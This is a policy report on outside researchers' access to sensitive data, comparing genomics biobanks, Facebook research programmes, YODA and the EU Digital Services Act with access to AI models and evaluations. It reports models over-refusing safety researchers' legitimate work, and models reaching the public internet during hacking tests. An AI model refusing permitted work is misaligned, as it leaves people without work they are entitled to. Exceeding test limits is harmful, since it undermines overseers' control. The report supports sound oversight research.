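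UK Biobank has reason to be careful here, since it learned of the sales from a researcher who was probably in China. In 2019 it helped arrange a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese scientists to use its data. After the sales it banned particular institutions rather than the whole country, so other Chinese researchers still have access they could lose, which gives them a reason to report abuse.

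The organizations that controlled access were also slow to tell participants when their data was misused. The scientists leading the ABCD Study decided not to inform families about the race research because they thought doing so could do more harm than good. The families learned of it from the press, and the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* acknowledges that some were dismayed. UK Biobank's full board heard about the Xianyu listings a week after the first email. Participants began to receive individual messages a week later, after a minister had announced the breach in Parliament.

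Few participants left as a result. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. But withdrawal is a crude measure of trust, because a person who stays in this study may still refuse to join the next one.

### From downloads to secure environments

Repositories were moving away from downloads before these scandals, partly because the files had become so large. UK Biobank has never allowed researchers to download its full genome sequences, which run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes). *Federated, governed, and interoperable?* (Tangaro, Chiara and colleagues, 2026) adds a legal reason. Central archives require data to leave its country of origin, which can conflict with privacy laws such as the European Union's.

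Another approach is to have researchers analyze the data where it is stored. Genomics England, which runs the 100,000 Genomes Project, lets researchers work inside a secure system and does not routinely export records. A European network is developing a system in which each country keeps its own data and runs approved analyses sent from elsewhere. Tangaro and colleagues think the main obstacle is now getting countries to agree on rules and on how to describe the data, rather than building the systems. They also warn that publicly funded projects can become dependent on a commercial cloud provider and face unpredictable costs.

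A secure environment lets the gatekeeper record what people do and cut off their access. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, called the end of participant-level downloads the most important of UK Biobank's changes because it addressed the weakness of relying on trust. But the records on Xianyu had come from a platform of this kind. A secure environment is much less useful if nobody checks what researchers export from it.

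UK Biobank estimates that checking by hand at its present scale would need more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying software to do most of the work. Its chief executive said in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that the software should be ready by early 2027. In the committee's timetable, the part that makes the decisions is due between April and June. Until then, researchers will depend on a manual service with limited capacity, and at first they won't be able to take out any results.

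Researchers have also lost some flexibility. When UK Biobank ended most downloads in 2024, scientists who work with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank gave exemptions to about 200 institutions. A fixed set of tools especially limits research on new methods, which may need software the platform's designers did not anticipate.

The larger loss came on 23 April 2026, when UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone at the government's request and stopped analyses that were still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say they could expect access again in early May. Some wrote back about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funding milestones. The committee found their tone respectful but increasingly impatient. There were few complaints, with 97 messages about the incident by 7 May compared with 1,182 on routine matters.

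The promised reopening was postponed to September, and the platform did not reopen then either. In October an outside security firm confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that UK Biobank was still awaiting official approval to reopen it. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months, which should offset much of the harm to long studies but less of the harm to students whose funding has run out.

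Researchers with downloaded copies of the data could have kept working through all this. Those copies were a security risk, but they also meant that no single organisation could halt the whole field in a morning.

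## What changes when the company holding the data is the one being studied?

An AI company that decides who may examine its model has a stake in the findings, which could embarrass it, delay a release or drive away customers. NIH's data access committees rarely have this conflict of interest, since they seldom have to approve research about NIH. The genomics rules remain a good guide to handling sensitive material, but social media researchers have far more experience of asking a company for evidence about itself.

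### How far the genomics comparison goes

Much of the genomics system transfers well to AI. Weights and dangerous transcripts, like individual genomes, are too sensitive to publish, and purpose limits make sense for them too. A company could provide a version of its model with few safeguards for tests of biological risk and forbid any other use. It is also reasonable to check who applicants are and hold an institution responsible for them, although Pesta's case shows that credentials reveal little about intentions.

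The comparison with genomics starts to fail here because the rules protect different interests. In genomics, the committee applies limits that participants set when they gave consent. Most AI internals have no participants, so the company writes the limits itself, and they protect its business as well as the public. If it refuses a request "for security reasons", an outsider who can't see the material can't tell which of the two it is protecting.

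Repositories also benefit when researchers use their data. UK Biobank can count each of its 18,000 papers as a success, whatever the paper found about heart disease. A company, however, may lose from a bad finding about its model. Outside research offers it benefits such as free testing and a reputation for openness, but it gains most from studies that reassure the public or find problems that are easy to fix. A company that approved requests according to how much it expected to gain could reject the most important studies without breaking its own rules.

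A leaked genome exposes one person and their relatives, while leaked weights could help attackers harm many people who have no connection with the company. This justifies tighter security for weights than NIH requires for downloads, but it doesn't justify giving the company a say over which questions researchers ask. Some restrictions on AI material could also expire, because the danger from a particular model fades as open models catch up, whereas a genome stays sensitive for the lifetimes of its owner and their children.

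### Social Science One and the missing users

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promoted a plan to give academics data on how people interacted with posts and links on Facebook, so that they could study misinformation. Facebook prepared the data, and Social Science One, a consortium founded that year, gave approved researchers access to it.

Researchers waited more than a year for the data. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (September 2021) reported that they had been using it for two years, while other coverage dated the dataset to 2020. The dataset covered every web address shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. For each address, according to an addendum to Allen's *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2021), it included views, clicks, shares and reactions, and users' age, gender, country and political identity.

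Researchers knew that the 100-share threshold could distort even basic statistics, and they could allow for it. They did not know that Facebook had left out all US users with no detectable political leanings, roughly half of its users in the country. Suppose that 12% of politically engaged users clicked on a false story, and 2% of everyone else did. If the two groups were the same size, the true figure would be 7%, but the dataset would show 12% and nothing in it would look wrong.

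Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the gap by comparing the restricted data with a report Facebook had published in August 2021. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) identifies that report as the Widely Viewed Content Report. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* says the company blamed a "technical error". Facebook apologised on a call with about three dozen researchers on 10 September and said that data from other countries were unaffected. Business Insider reported that a full correction would take weeks.

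There is no good evidence that Facebook did this deliberately, but the company had already benefited from the dataset's reputation. When a study suggested that misinformation on Facebook got six times as much engagement as factual posts, a spokesperson told Business Insider that studies of the Social Science One data gave a very different picture of what reached the most people.

The flaw affected an unknown number of papers. The researchers behind the addendum needed Facebook's help to correct the error, and they accepted an invitation from its academic partnership team to find out how their own results had been affected. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Werdmuller, 2021) quotes a researcher named Buntain, who concluded that researchers should have demanded more effort to show that the data were valid. Social Science One's academics could help decide who received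 the data, but that role gave them no assurance about what Facebook had included.

### The Ad Observatory's separate record

New York University's Ad Observatory collected its own data through volunteers, who installed a browser extension that recorded political ads on Facebook so that researchers could study how advertisers targeted people. According to Verdict, the project's lead researcher, Laura Edelson, said its work had uncovered systemic flaws in Facebook's public ad library. A separate record of what users saw can reveal omissions that are hard to detect from a company's archive alone.

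Facebook announced on 3 August 2021 that it had disabled the researchers' accounts. Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021) quotes Facebook's accusation that they had collected data by "unauthorized means". Edelson said the shutdown came hours after her team told Facebook that it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. She also said that the shutdown cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project's data (Flux, 2021). The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation, because Facebook had already demanded, shortly before the 2020 election, that the project stop collecting data.

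The company said it was protecting privacy in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later Levine, an FTC official, wrote to Zuckerberg that it was inaccurate to suggest the order required the suspensions, and that Facebook had since acknowledged this (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, 2021). A letter from senators quotes him as saying the order did not bar exceptions "for good-faith research in the public interest" (U.S. Senate, 2021).

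Facebook had reason to police the collection of users' data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of people through a researcher's app. According to *Facebook’s Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn’t Hold Up* (Edelman, 2021), the company also said it had spent months trying to give three of the NYU researchers the access they wanted while protecting privacy. But *Facebook Fiercely Guards The Privacy Of Its Advertisers*, a mailing-list post, reports that Facebook's terms let it read papers before publication and remove whatever it considered confidential. Even without that condition, the researchers would have had to check Facebook's records using data that Facebook supplied.

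An AI company can treat independent testers much the same way. Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account may be breaking the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account. The company may be sincere when it cites privacy or security, but it should not be the only judge of whether that reason is sufficient.

### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Two entrepreneurs created it in 2011 and offered it to digital publishers, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). Some of what people found with it embarrassed Facebook. Social Media Today says the company responded with its Widely Viewed Content Report, and that most of the CrowdTangle team lost their jobs in 2021 after managers raised concerns. The Widely Viewed Content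 Report also exposed the gap in the Social Science One data, so researchers caught that error partly because Facebook was trying to counter the CrowdTangle findings.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reported that researchers and non-profit groups had protested. In a notice on its website, *CrowdTangle*, Meta recommends the Meta Content Library instead and says the library was designed to meet new transparency rules while protecting privacy and security.

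Applicants for access to CrowdTangle's replacement must come from academic or non-profit institutions that do scientific or public-interest research. This resembles NIH's rules, and better protection for users' data is a benefit. But Columbia Journalism Review reported on a joint investigation that found the replacement had fewer features than CrowdTangle, the application process was slow, and some journalists couldn't get access. Hundreds of researchers called the new library insufficient, according to OPB.

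Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and the resulting shortage of data is becoming a problem for policy. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to new protections for American teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether those protections work. The same question applies when a company promises to make an AI model safer. To check, outsiders need access for at least as long as the promise is in effect.

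### Letting Yale decide

Drug companies have a conflict of interest much like that of AI companies, because a new analysis of an old trial might show that a profitable medicine is less effective or less safe than doctors believed. When the industry came under pressure to be more open, Johnson & Johnson looked for an independent organisation to handle researchers' requests for data, according to Future of Privacy Forum (2023). It chose the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, and the two have worked together since 2014.

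A researcher sends YODA a proposal, and reviewers, including clinical researchers and academics from outside the company, decide whether she should get the data. If they approve, Johnson & Johnson makes the records available without patients' identities, along with documentation. "J&J transfers full authority to us," Joseph Ross, one of the project's founders, said in Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017). He added that YODA tries to publish both the requests and its responses. Publishing them lets a refused applicant compare her proposal with ones that succeeded, and lets anyone look for a pattern in the refusals.

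The agreement also defined in advance which trials researchers could ask about. BioCentury's *J&J partners with Yale to vet data requests* lists trials accepted for publication and trials of products from J&J's Janssen unit that were either approved in the US and Europe or abandoned during development. Including abandoned products matters because a company might otherwise share data only about its successes.

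Johnson & Johnson says that YODA has approved most requests for the company's data. The project, which now has other partners too, has enabled hundreds of publications, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. This is good evidence that a company can let someone else decide who gets its data without making access impossible. It is weaker evidence that other companies would agree to this, because Johnson & Johnson volunteered.

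YODA decides on requests for the data, but the company supplies it, so YODA's independence does not guarantee that a file is complete. Outsiders can at least check a trial's data against the published results. They have much less to check an AI company's internal tests against, because those tests may never appear in a journal or reach a regulator. An AI version of YODA would also need reviewers who could judge whether an artefact might help someone plan an attack.

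### A regulator with the power to order access

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Article 40(4) requires these services to give vetted researchers access to non-public data for studying "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections and children. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

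A researcher can apply to the regulator in her own country or in the country where the company has its EU base, but the second regulator makes the decision. This is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered when its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) appeared. The deciding regulator checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and needs them for an eligible purpose. If she passes, the regulator requests the data from the company. The company can object that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to change the request. The regulator can also end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions, as the law firm Matheson explains.

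The detailed rules, known as a delegated act, took effect in October 2025. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team, from two Dutch universities, applied the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and internal guidelines for moderators. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, say that the refusal arrived on 19 February 2026 and that the application had failed five of the seven criteria. Although they worked full time at universities, they had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

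Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They had prepared something like a grant application, when they needed a legal case written with their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also think such sensitive data warrant strict safeguards. Their view is generous to the regulator, but if experienced specialists can fail this way, a small research group without a legal department has little chance.

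Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites an official who said no researcher had obtained access by then. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference on 16 September that regulators still had not approved any applications. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, describes only a request for access in its own announcement, although Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote earlier in September, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that it was already using such access to investigate Google's AI summaries.

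Nearly 11 months without an approval is a poor start, even for a new system. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, which draws on an 18-month pilot with regulators and platforms, recommends simpler procedures and funding for independent research infrastructure. Both would help, but a study of an AI model may need a much faster decision, because the developer could replace the model before the regulator finishes reviewing the application.

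Approval may also lead to a dispute over what the company must hand over, because the Act never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by taking the word to mean anonymous, aggregated figures in datasets they have defined themselves. The rules require companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold so researchers know what to ask for, but Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. GESIS is building a monitor to track the catalogues.

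Article 40(12), a separate provision on publicly accessible data, has been in use for longer, and the companies themselves decide on applications made under it. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the provision's first year. The European Commission can punish this kind of conduct. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access, according to European Interest's *Commission*. It has also fined X and accepted commitments from the online shop AliExpress.

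On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and its duties under the Act begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine think this could let researchers examine how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, and perhaps how its training affects the information people receive. They are less sure how far the duties extend to conversations that don't involve a web search. Article 40 was written for services the public already uses, so it is unlikely to give researchers access to the weights of an unreleased model.

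### Who should decide, and how would anyone notice a gap?

A company under study should not have the final say over who studies it. YODA is the best precedent for giving that power to an outside body, and Article 40 is the best precedent for dealing with a company that won't agree. A regulator is still a poor choice if it can't decide quickly. For AI, a sensible combination would be an independent committee for ordinary requests and a regulator that can overrule a company that refuses to cooperate.

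Having someone else make the decision would not have revealed that users were missing from Facebook's data. Researchers need a separate way to check the data they receive, and the cases suggest several.

| Case | What it implies about control of access | A check for missing AI material |
|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Independent vetting is not enough if the company alone prepares the data | Compare totals in the data with figures produced for another purpose, such as billing |
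| Ad Observatory | The company should not be able to shut down independent collection on its own | Send test queries through ordinary accounts, then look for them in the logs supplied |
| CrowdTangle | Access needs a guaranteed term, with notice before it ends | Keep old results and repeat the same searches in any replacement |
| YODA | A company can hand over the decision by contract | Agree in advance which tests count, and number every run, including abandoned ones |
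| Article 40 | A regulator can compel access but needs enough staff to decide promptly | Require a detailed catalogue, with penalties for leaving things out |

The planted queries are probably the easiest of these checks to run. If an evaluator sends 200 queries at random times and only 100 appear in the logs, the logs are incomplete, even if every remaining record is genuine. The company must not be able to recognise the evaluator's accounts, or it could take care to keep those records. This check would not reveal whether the company had altered a model's responses before returning them. To detect that, an evaluator would need to see some of the model's internals, as in Goyal and colleagues' second audit, or watch the company run the model.

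Internal tests are harder to check because outsiders don't generate any of the records. Numbering the runs helps only if the numbers come from a system staff can't easily edit and someone outside the company receives them before the results are known. Even then, a company could run a potentially embarrassing test on a machine the system doesn't cover. Records of computing use might reveal a large unlisted training run, but a short test would be easy to miss.

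## Who should be admitted, and what does the law require?

AI companies currently choose most of the people who could send the planted queries and check the numbered test runs. Few laws require a company to give anyone access, so an outsider who wants more access than an ordinary customer has must usually persuade the company.

### The ways in

The easiest support for safety researchers to get is credit for ordinary API use. Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists two programmes that provide it. OpenAI offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic offered $1,000 or sometimes more. Both companies' standard usage policies still applied, so the credits did not change what researchers were allowed to ask.

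Fellowships bring outsiders closer to the people who build the models. Anthropic ran its own fellowship. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each provided many mentors for MATS, an independent training programme for safety researchers, while OpenAI provided one. A mentor can save a newcomer months of work, but will probably also steer her towards questions that interest the company. Anthropic gave one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, the same access as an employee.

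The institute found no mentoring or funding at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. This mattered less at DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu, which at the time published the weights of their best models, so researchers could study them without applying.

Trusted-user schemes relax particular safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Organisations that need a model's help with computer security can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

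The deepest access goes to third-party evaluators. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as evaluators. OpenAI said it had given assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the release candidates. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce as the four embedded assessors the company chose in November 2026.

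This group is hard for a new organisation to join. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and says that developers decide when and how deeply to involve them. But an organisation can hardly gain experience with unreleased models until a company gives it access.

The people left out include academics who need a model's internals but don't sell evaluations, since $1,000 of queries doesn't give them access to activations or checkpoints. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, points out that EU law often defines researchers by their affiliation with a research organisation. This can exclude people at groups that also do advocacy, where much of the research on AI's social effects takes place.

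### Safeguards that stop safety research

Models may refuse to help even researchers who have an account. Several safety researchers complained about refusals in the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. The essay had predicted that safeguards would not hold outsiders back much, because its author had not seen safety researchers make such complaints.

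One said that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for his team's work on AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it might be working against its users). He understood that Anthropic's new Fable model refused an even broader range of work. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, said that during his first five days with Fable, it fairly often blocked his strategy research, which involved reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Fable once blocked him when he asked about a claim that the human brain is undertrained.

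These are anecdotes from a few people over a short period, and the commenters had to guess which filter stopped them. A researcher who doesn't know why a model refused can't tell whether to rephrase the question or apply for an exemption.

Safeguards can also distort evaluators' measurements. A METR employee wrote that having to work permanently under Fable's safeguards would badly damage METR's ability to measure how well the model does AI research. OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for pre-release tests. Another commenter said Apollo had no such version of Fable. The commenters knew of schemes that relaxed safeguards for cybersecurity, but knew of none for AI research.

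Commenters also disagreed about whether METR should say publicly if it had special access to Fable. Some thought it reasonable to stay silent, because an announcement could attract hackers and lead other groups to demand the same access from Anthropic. Others replied that a company can easily refuse such demands, and that evaluators were making the companies' arguments for them. The critics have the better case, because nobody else can tell how much evaluators' findings are worth if evaluators keep quiet about the access they lack. The METR employee added that METR is not very adversarial towards the companies in its daily work, and doesn't ask for everything it could have. An evaluator may have good reasons for such restraint, but one would also expect it from an organisation that needs the company's goodwill for its next project.

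### How much does it matter if outsiders have worse models?

The essay was mainly about outsiders who use AI to do their own work. Its author expected publicly available models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argued that even a constant delay would matter more and more. The argument depends on "uplift", the number of times faster people work with AI than without it. If *T* is the date and *δ* is the delay, the insiders' advantage is:

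advantage = uplift(*T*) / uplift(*T* − *δ*)

With a fixed delay, the ratio of insiders' uplift to outsiders' stays the same if uplift grows exponentially and rises if it grows faster. In the essay's forecast for software research, insiders in June 2028 work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders with a three-month-old model work about twice as fast, so the insiders' advantage is 1.4. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, an advantage of about 9. By May they are 1,700 and 84, an advantage of about 20.

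The author expects this to overstate the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software research. The forecast is also very speculative. But the case for narrowing the gap doesn't depend on a 20-fold advantage, since an outside group checking a company's claims will fall behind if the company can produce and revise them several times faster.

The essay lists five causes of the gap, from most to least worrying: companies may never release a model, release it late, put safeguards around it, charge too much or limit its use, or keep methods such as fine-tuning to themselves. The author thought it plausible that the models of mid-2026 would be the last that companies sold widely. A commenter objected that companies need better products to keep their revenue growing. The author replied by putting the chance at perhaps 10% and noting that a company could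 still sell to selected partners. The evidence so far favors the objection, since OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra is a commercial product.

Another commenter made a more important distinction, between using a model to do research and studying the model itself. Studying a model requires the ability to fine-tune it, access its internals and write the start of its replies. A company that sold everyone its best model could close the productivity gap and still leave outsiders unable to find out how the model works.

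The same commenter argued that companies have a selfish reason to provide these tools. As models become more dangerous, a company will want systems that remain safe even if an employee is malicious. Once it has built a fine-tuning service that such an employee can't easily abuse, offering it to outsiders requires little more. He argued that the added risk is small if there are a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access. This is persuasive for a service that runs on the company's machines, though outsiders may still be easier to impersonate than colleagues.

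### Company, panel, government or nobody?

There are four main ways to decide who gets access. The comparison below is a judgement based largely on how similar arrangements have worked for genetic, medical and social media data.

| Who chooses? | Selection criteria | Appeals | Conflict of interest | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Trust, security and fit with its own plans | Usually only to the company | Severe: the findings may hurt it | Low | Familiar groups and unthreatening questions |
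| An independent panel | Published tests of purpose, skill and security | A second panel can reconsider | Members may know or compete with applicants | Moderate: reviewers and staff need paying | Established institutions and conventional projects |
| A government body | Formal standards for skill, security and independence | Formal review or the courts | Political pressure and national economic interests | High, especially for small groups | Large firms and the country's own citizens |
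| Nobody: anyone may test under a safe harbour | None beforehand, but testers must follow rules of conduct | Needed after a suspension | The company may judge who acted in good faith | Low for testers; the company must sort their reports | Faults that show up in public products |

Companies sometimes choose outside assessors well. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's embedded assessments but calls the assessors "four good picks" (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But good choices don't show that a less welcome applicant would have got a fair hearing. Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers in 2024 and found that control over admission let companies favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. They also doubted that the selection processes had enough staff or transparency to earn trust.

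A panel like YODA's takes the decision away from the company, but it needs people who understand the most advanced models and have no stake in the outcome. Many of the best-qualified people work or have worked for an AI company, or want access themselves. Members would have to declare these interests and stay out of decisions in which they have a stake. The panel should also publish its decisions, as YODA tries to.

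A government has powers to compel companies that a panel lacks. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But governments have interests of their own. The department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same centre accredited evaluators, a group that had criticised the president's AI policy might reasonably worry about its application.

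Governments would be better suited to the narrower job of certifying that evaluators are competent and secure, with others deciding which studies go ahead. It is fair to ask about security even when nobody doubts an evaluator's motives. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models, running with fewer safeguards than usual, reached the public internet during outside tests of their hacking ability. One of the testers was the UK's AI Security Institute, so government laboratories should have to meet the same standard as other evaluators.

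A safe harbour suits research on the public product, because anyone can already use the product and malicious users won't wait for permission. It doesn't help a researcher who needs model checkpoints, and a panel is a better way to handle requests for them.

### What became of the 2024 proposals?

Shayne Longpre and colleagues made the best-known case for a safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked companies to protect researchers from account closures as well as lawsuits, because legal protection is of little use to a researcher who can't log in. Malicious users could pretend to be researchers, so the paper suggested that independent bodies such as universities vouch for genuine ones, or that companies offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

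Harrington and Vermeulen found that August that few developers had adequate appeals, and that the safe harbours in existing programmes for reporting flaws might not be enough to stop legal risk from discouraging research. Seven of their eight recommendations were for companies:

- subsidised API access;
- clear moderation, with fast appeals for researchers;
- full safe harbours;
- stable, clearly labelled model versions;
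- structured access to models and data;
- ways to collect information about how people use the models;
- transparency reports.

The eighth asked policymakers to create an access programme run by an independent intermediary.

Companies have since adopted parts of this. They offer small amounts of API credit and give a few evaluators far deeper access than anyone outside had in 2024. The European code of practice includes a safe harbour for some evaluators. Protection for everyone else is still patchy, and Brundage and colleagues were asking for targeted safe harbours in 2026. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to the eighth recommendation, but it is slow and unlikely to cover unreleased models.

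### Duties to disclose and duties to admit

Most AI laws that mention outside testing require a company to describe it, but far fewer require the company to allow it. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of law produce documents that contain the words "independent evaluation".

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | What must the company disclose? | Whom must it admit? |
|---|---|---|---|
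| EU AI Act | Binding | Technical documentation and serious incidents, to regulators | Experts appointed by the European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with the Act | Safety reports, to regulators | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Its safety framework, test summaries and use of outside evaluators | Nobody |
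| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and serious incidents | Nobody |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing to the public | Government testers |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | A roadmap for safety controls | An external auditor |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but as Harrington and Vermeulen noted, it does not set minimum conditions for outside research. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other means, including the source code. Companies can be made to give this access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints.

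The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by committing signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons. Qualified evaluators have relevant expertise and secure systems, and agree to protect confidential information. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

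A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could apply often, since few qualified organisations exist, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The company decides who is qualified, so a regulator should ask to see the applications it turned down.

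Signatories agree that, after a model's release, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. The exception for safer models applies here too.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators in court or by technical means such as closing an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

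One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* cited the code as a reason to expect evaluators to get versions with minimal safeguards. Apollo doesn't have such a version of Fable, but that alone doesn't prove a breach, because "an adequate number" of evaluators need not include Apollo. The promise not to retaliate clearly covers evaluators whom a company has admitted, but it is much less clear that it covers a stranger who tests the public product without asking.

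The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions. The law protects certain employees who report dangers but gives outside testers no comparable protection.

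New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law closely. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't give researchers a right of access either.

Disclosure still helps researchers. A published framework gives them a claim to check, and a company that reports that no outsider tested its model may be embarrassed into inviting outside testers next time. But if researchers doubt a published summary, neither law lets them see the test behind it.

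The federal executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government early access to their strongest models. Quartz (2026) reports that a classified test of a model's hacking ability determines whether the arrangement covers it, and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. According to Forlini (2026), the White House then decided to share its framework for vetting the models only with selected companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of dangerous tasks could help an attacker, but keeping the whole framework secret also prevents independent researchers from judging whether the tests are any good.

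The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies agreed to introduce internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

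In December the signatories (xAI is now part of SpaceX) agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board review by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) identifies a bigger gap. The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, while another could hire a firm with no ties to it and grant wide access, and both would have met their commitments. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of audits. Her company sells accredited assessments and would gain from such rules, but the example is still a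 good one.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He adds that they fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, its chief executive, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. The assessments can meet the accord and still fall short of the pledge because the accord requires so little. An accountant's annual review of a company's safety controls might satisfy it, even if the accountant never queried a model and no academic gained access.

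### Secrets, personal data and foreign citizens

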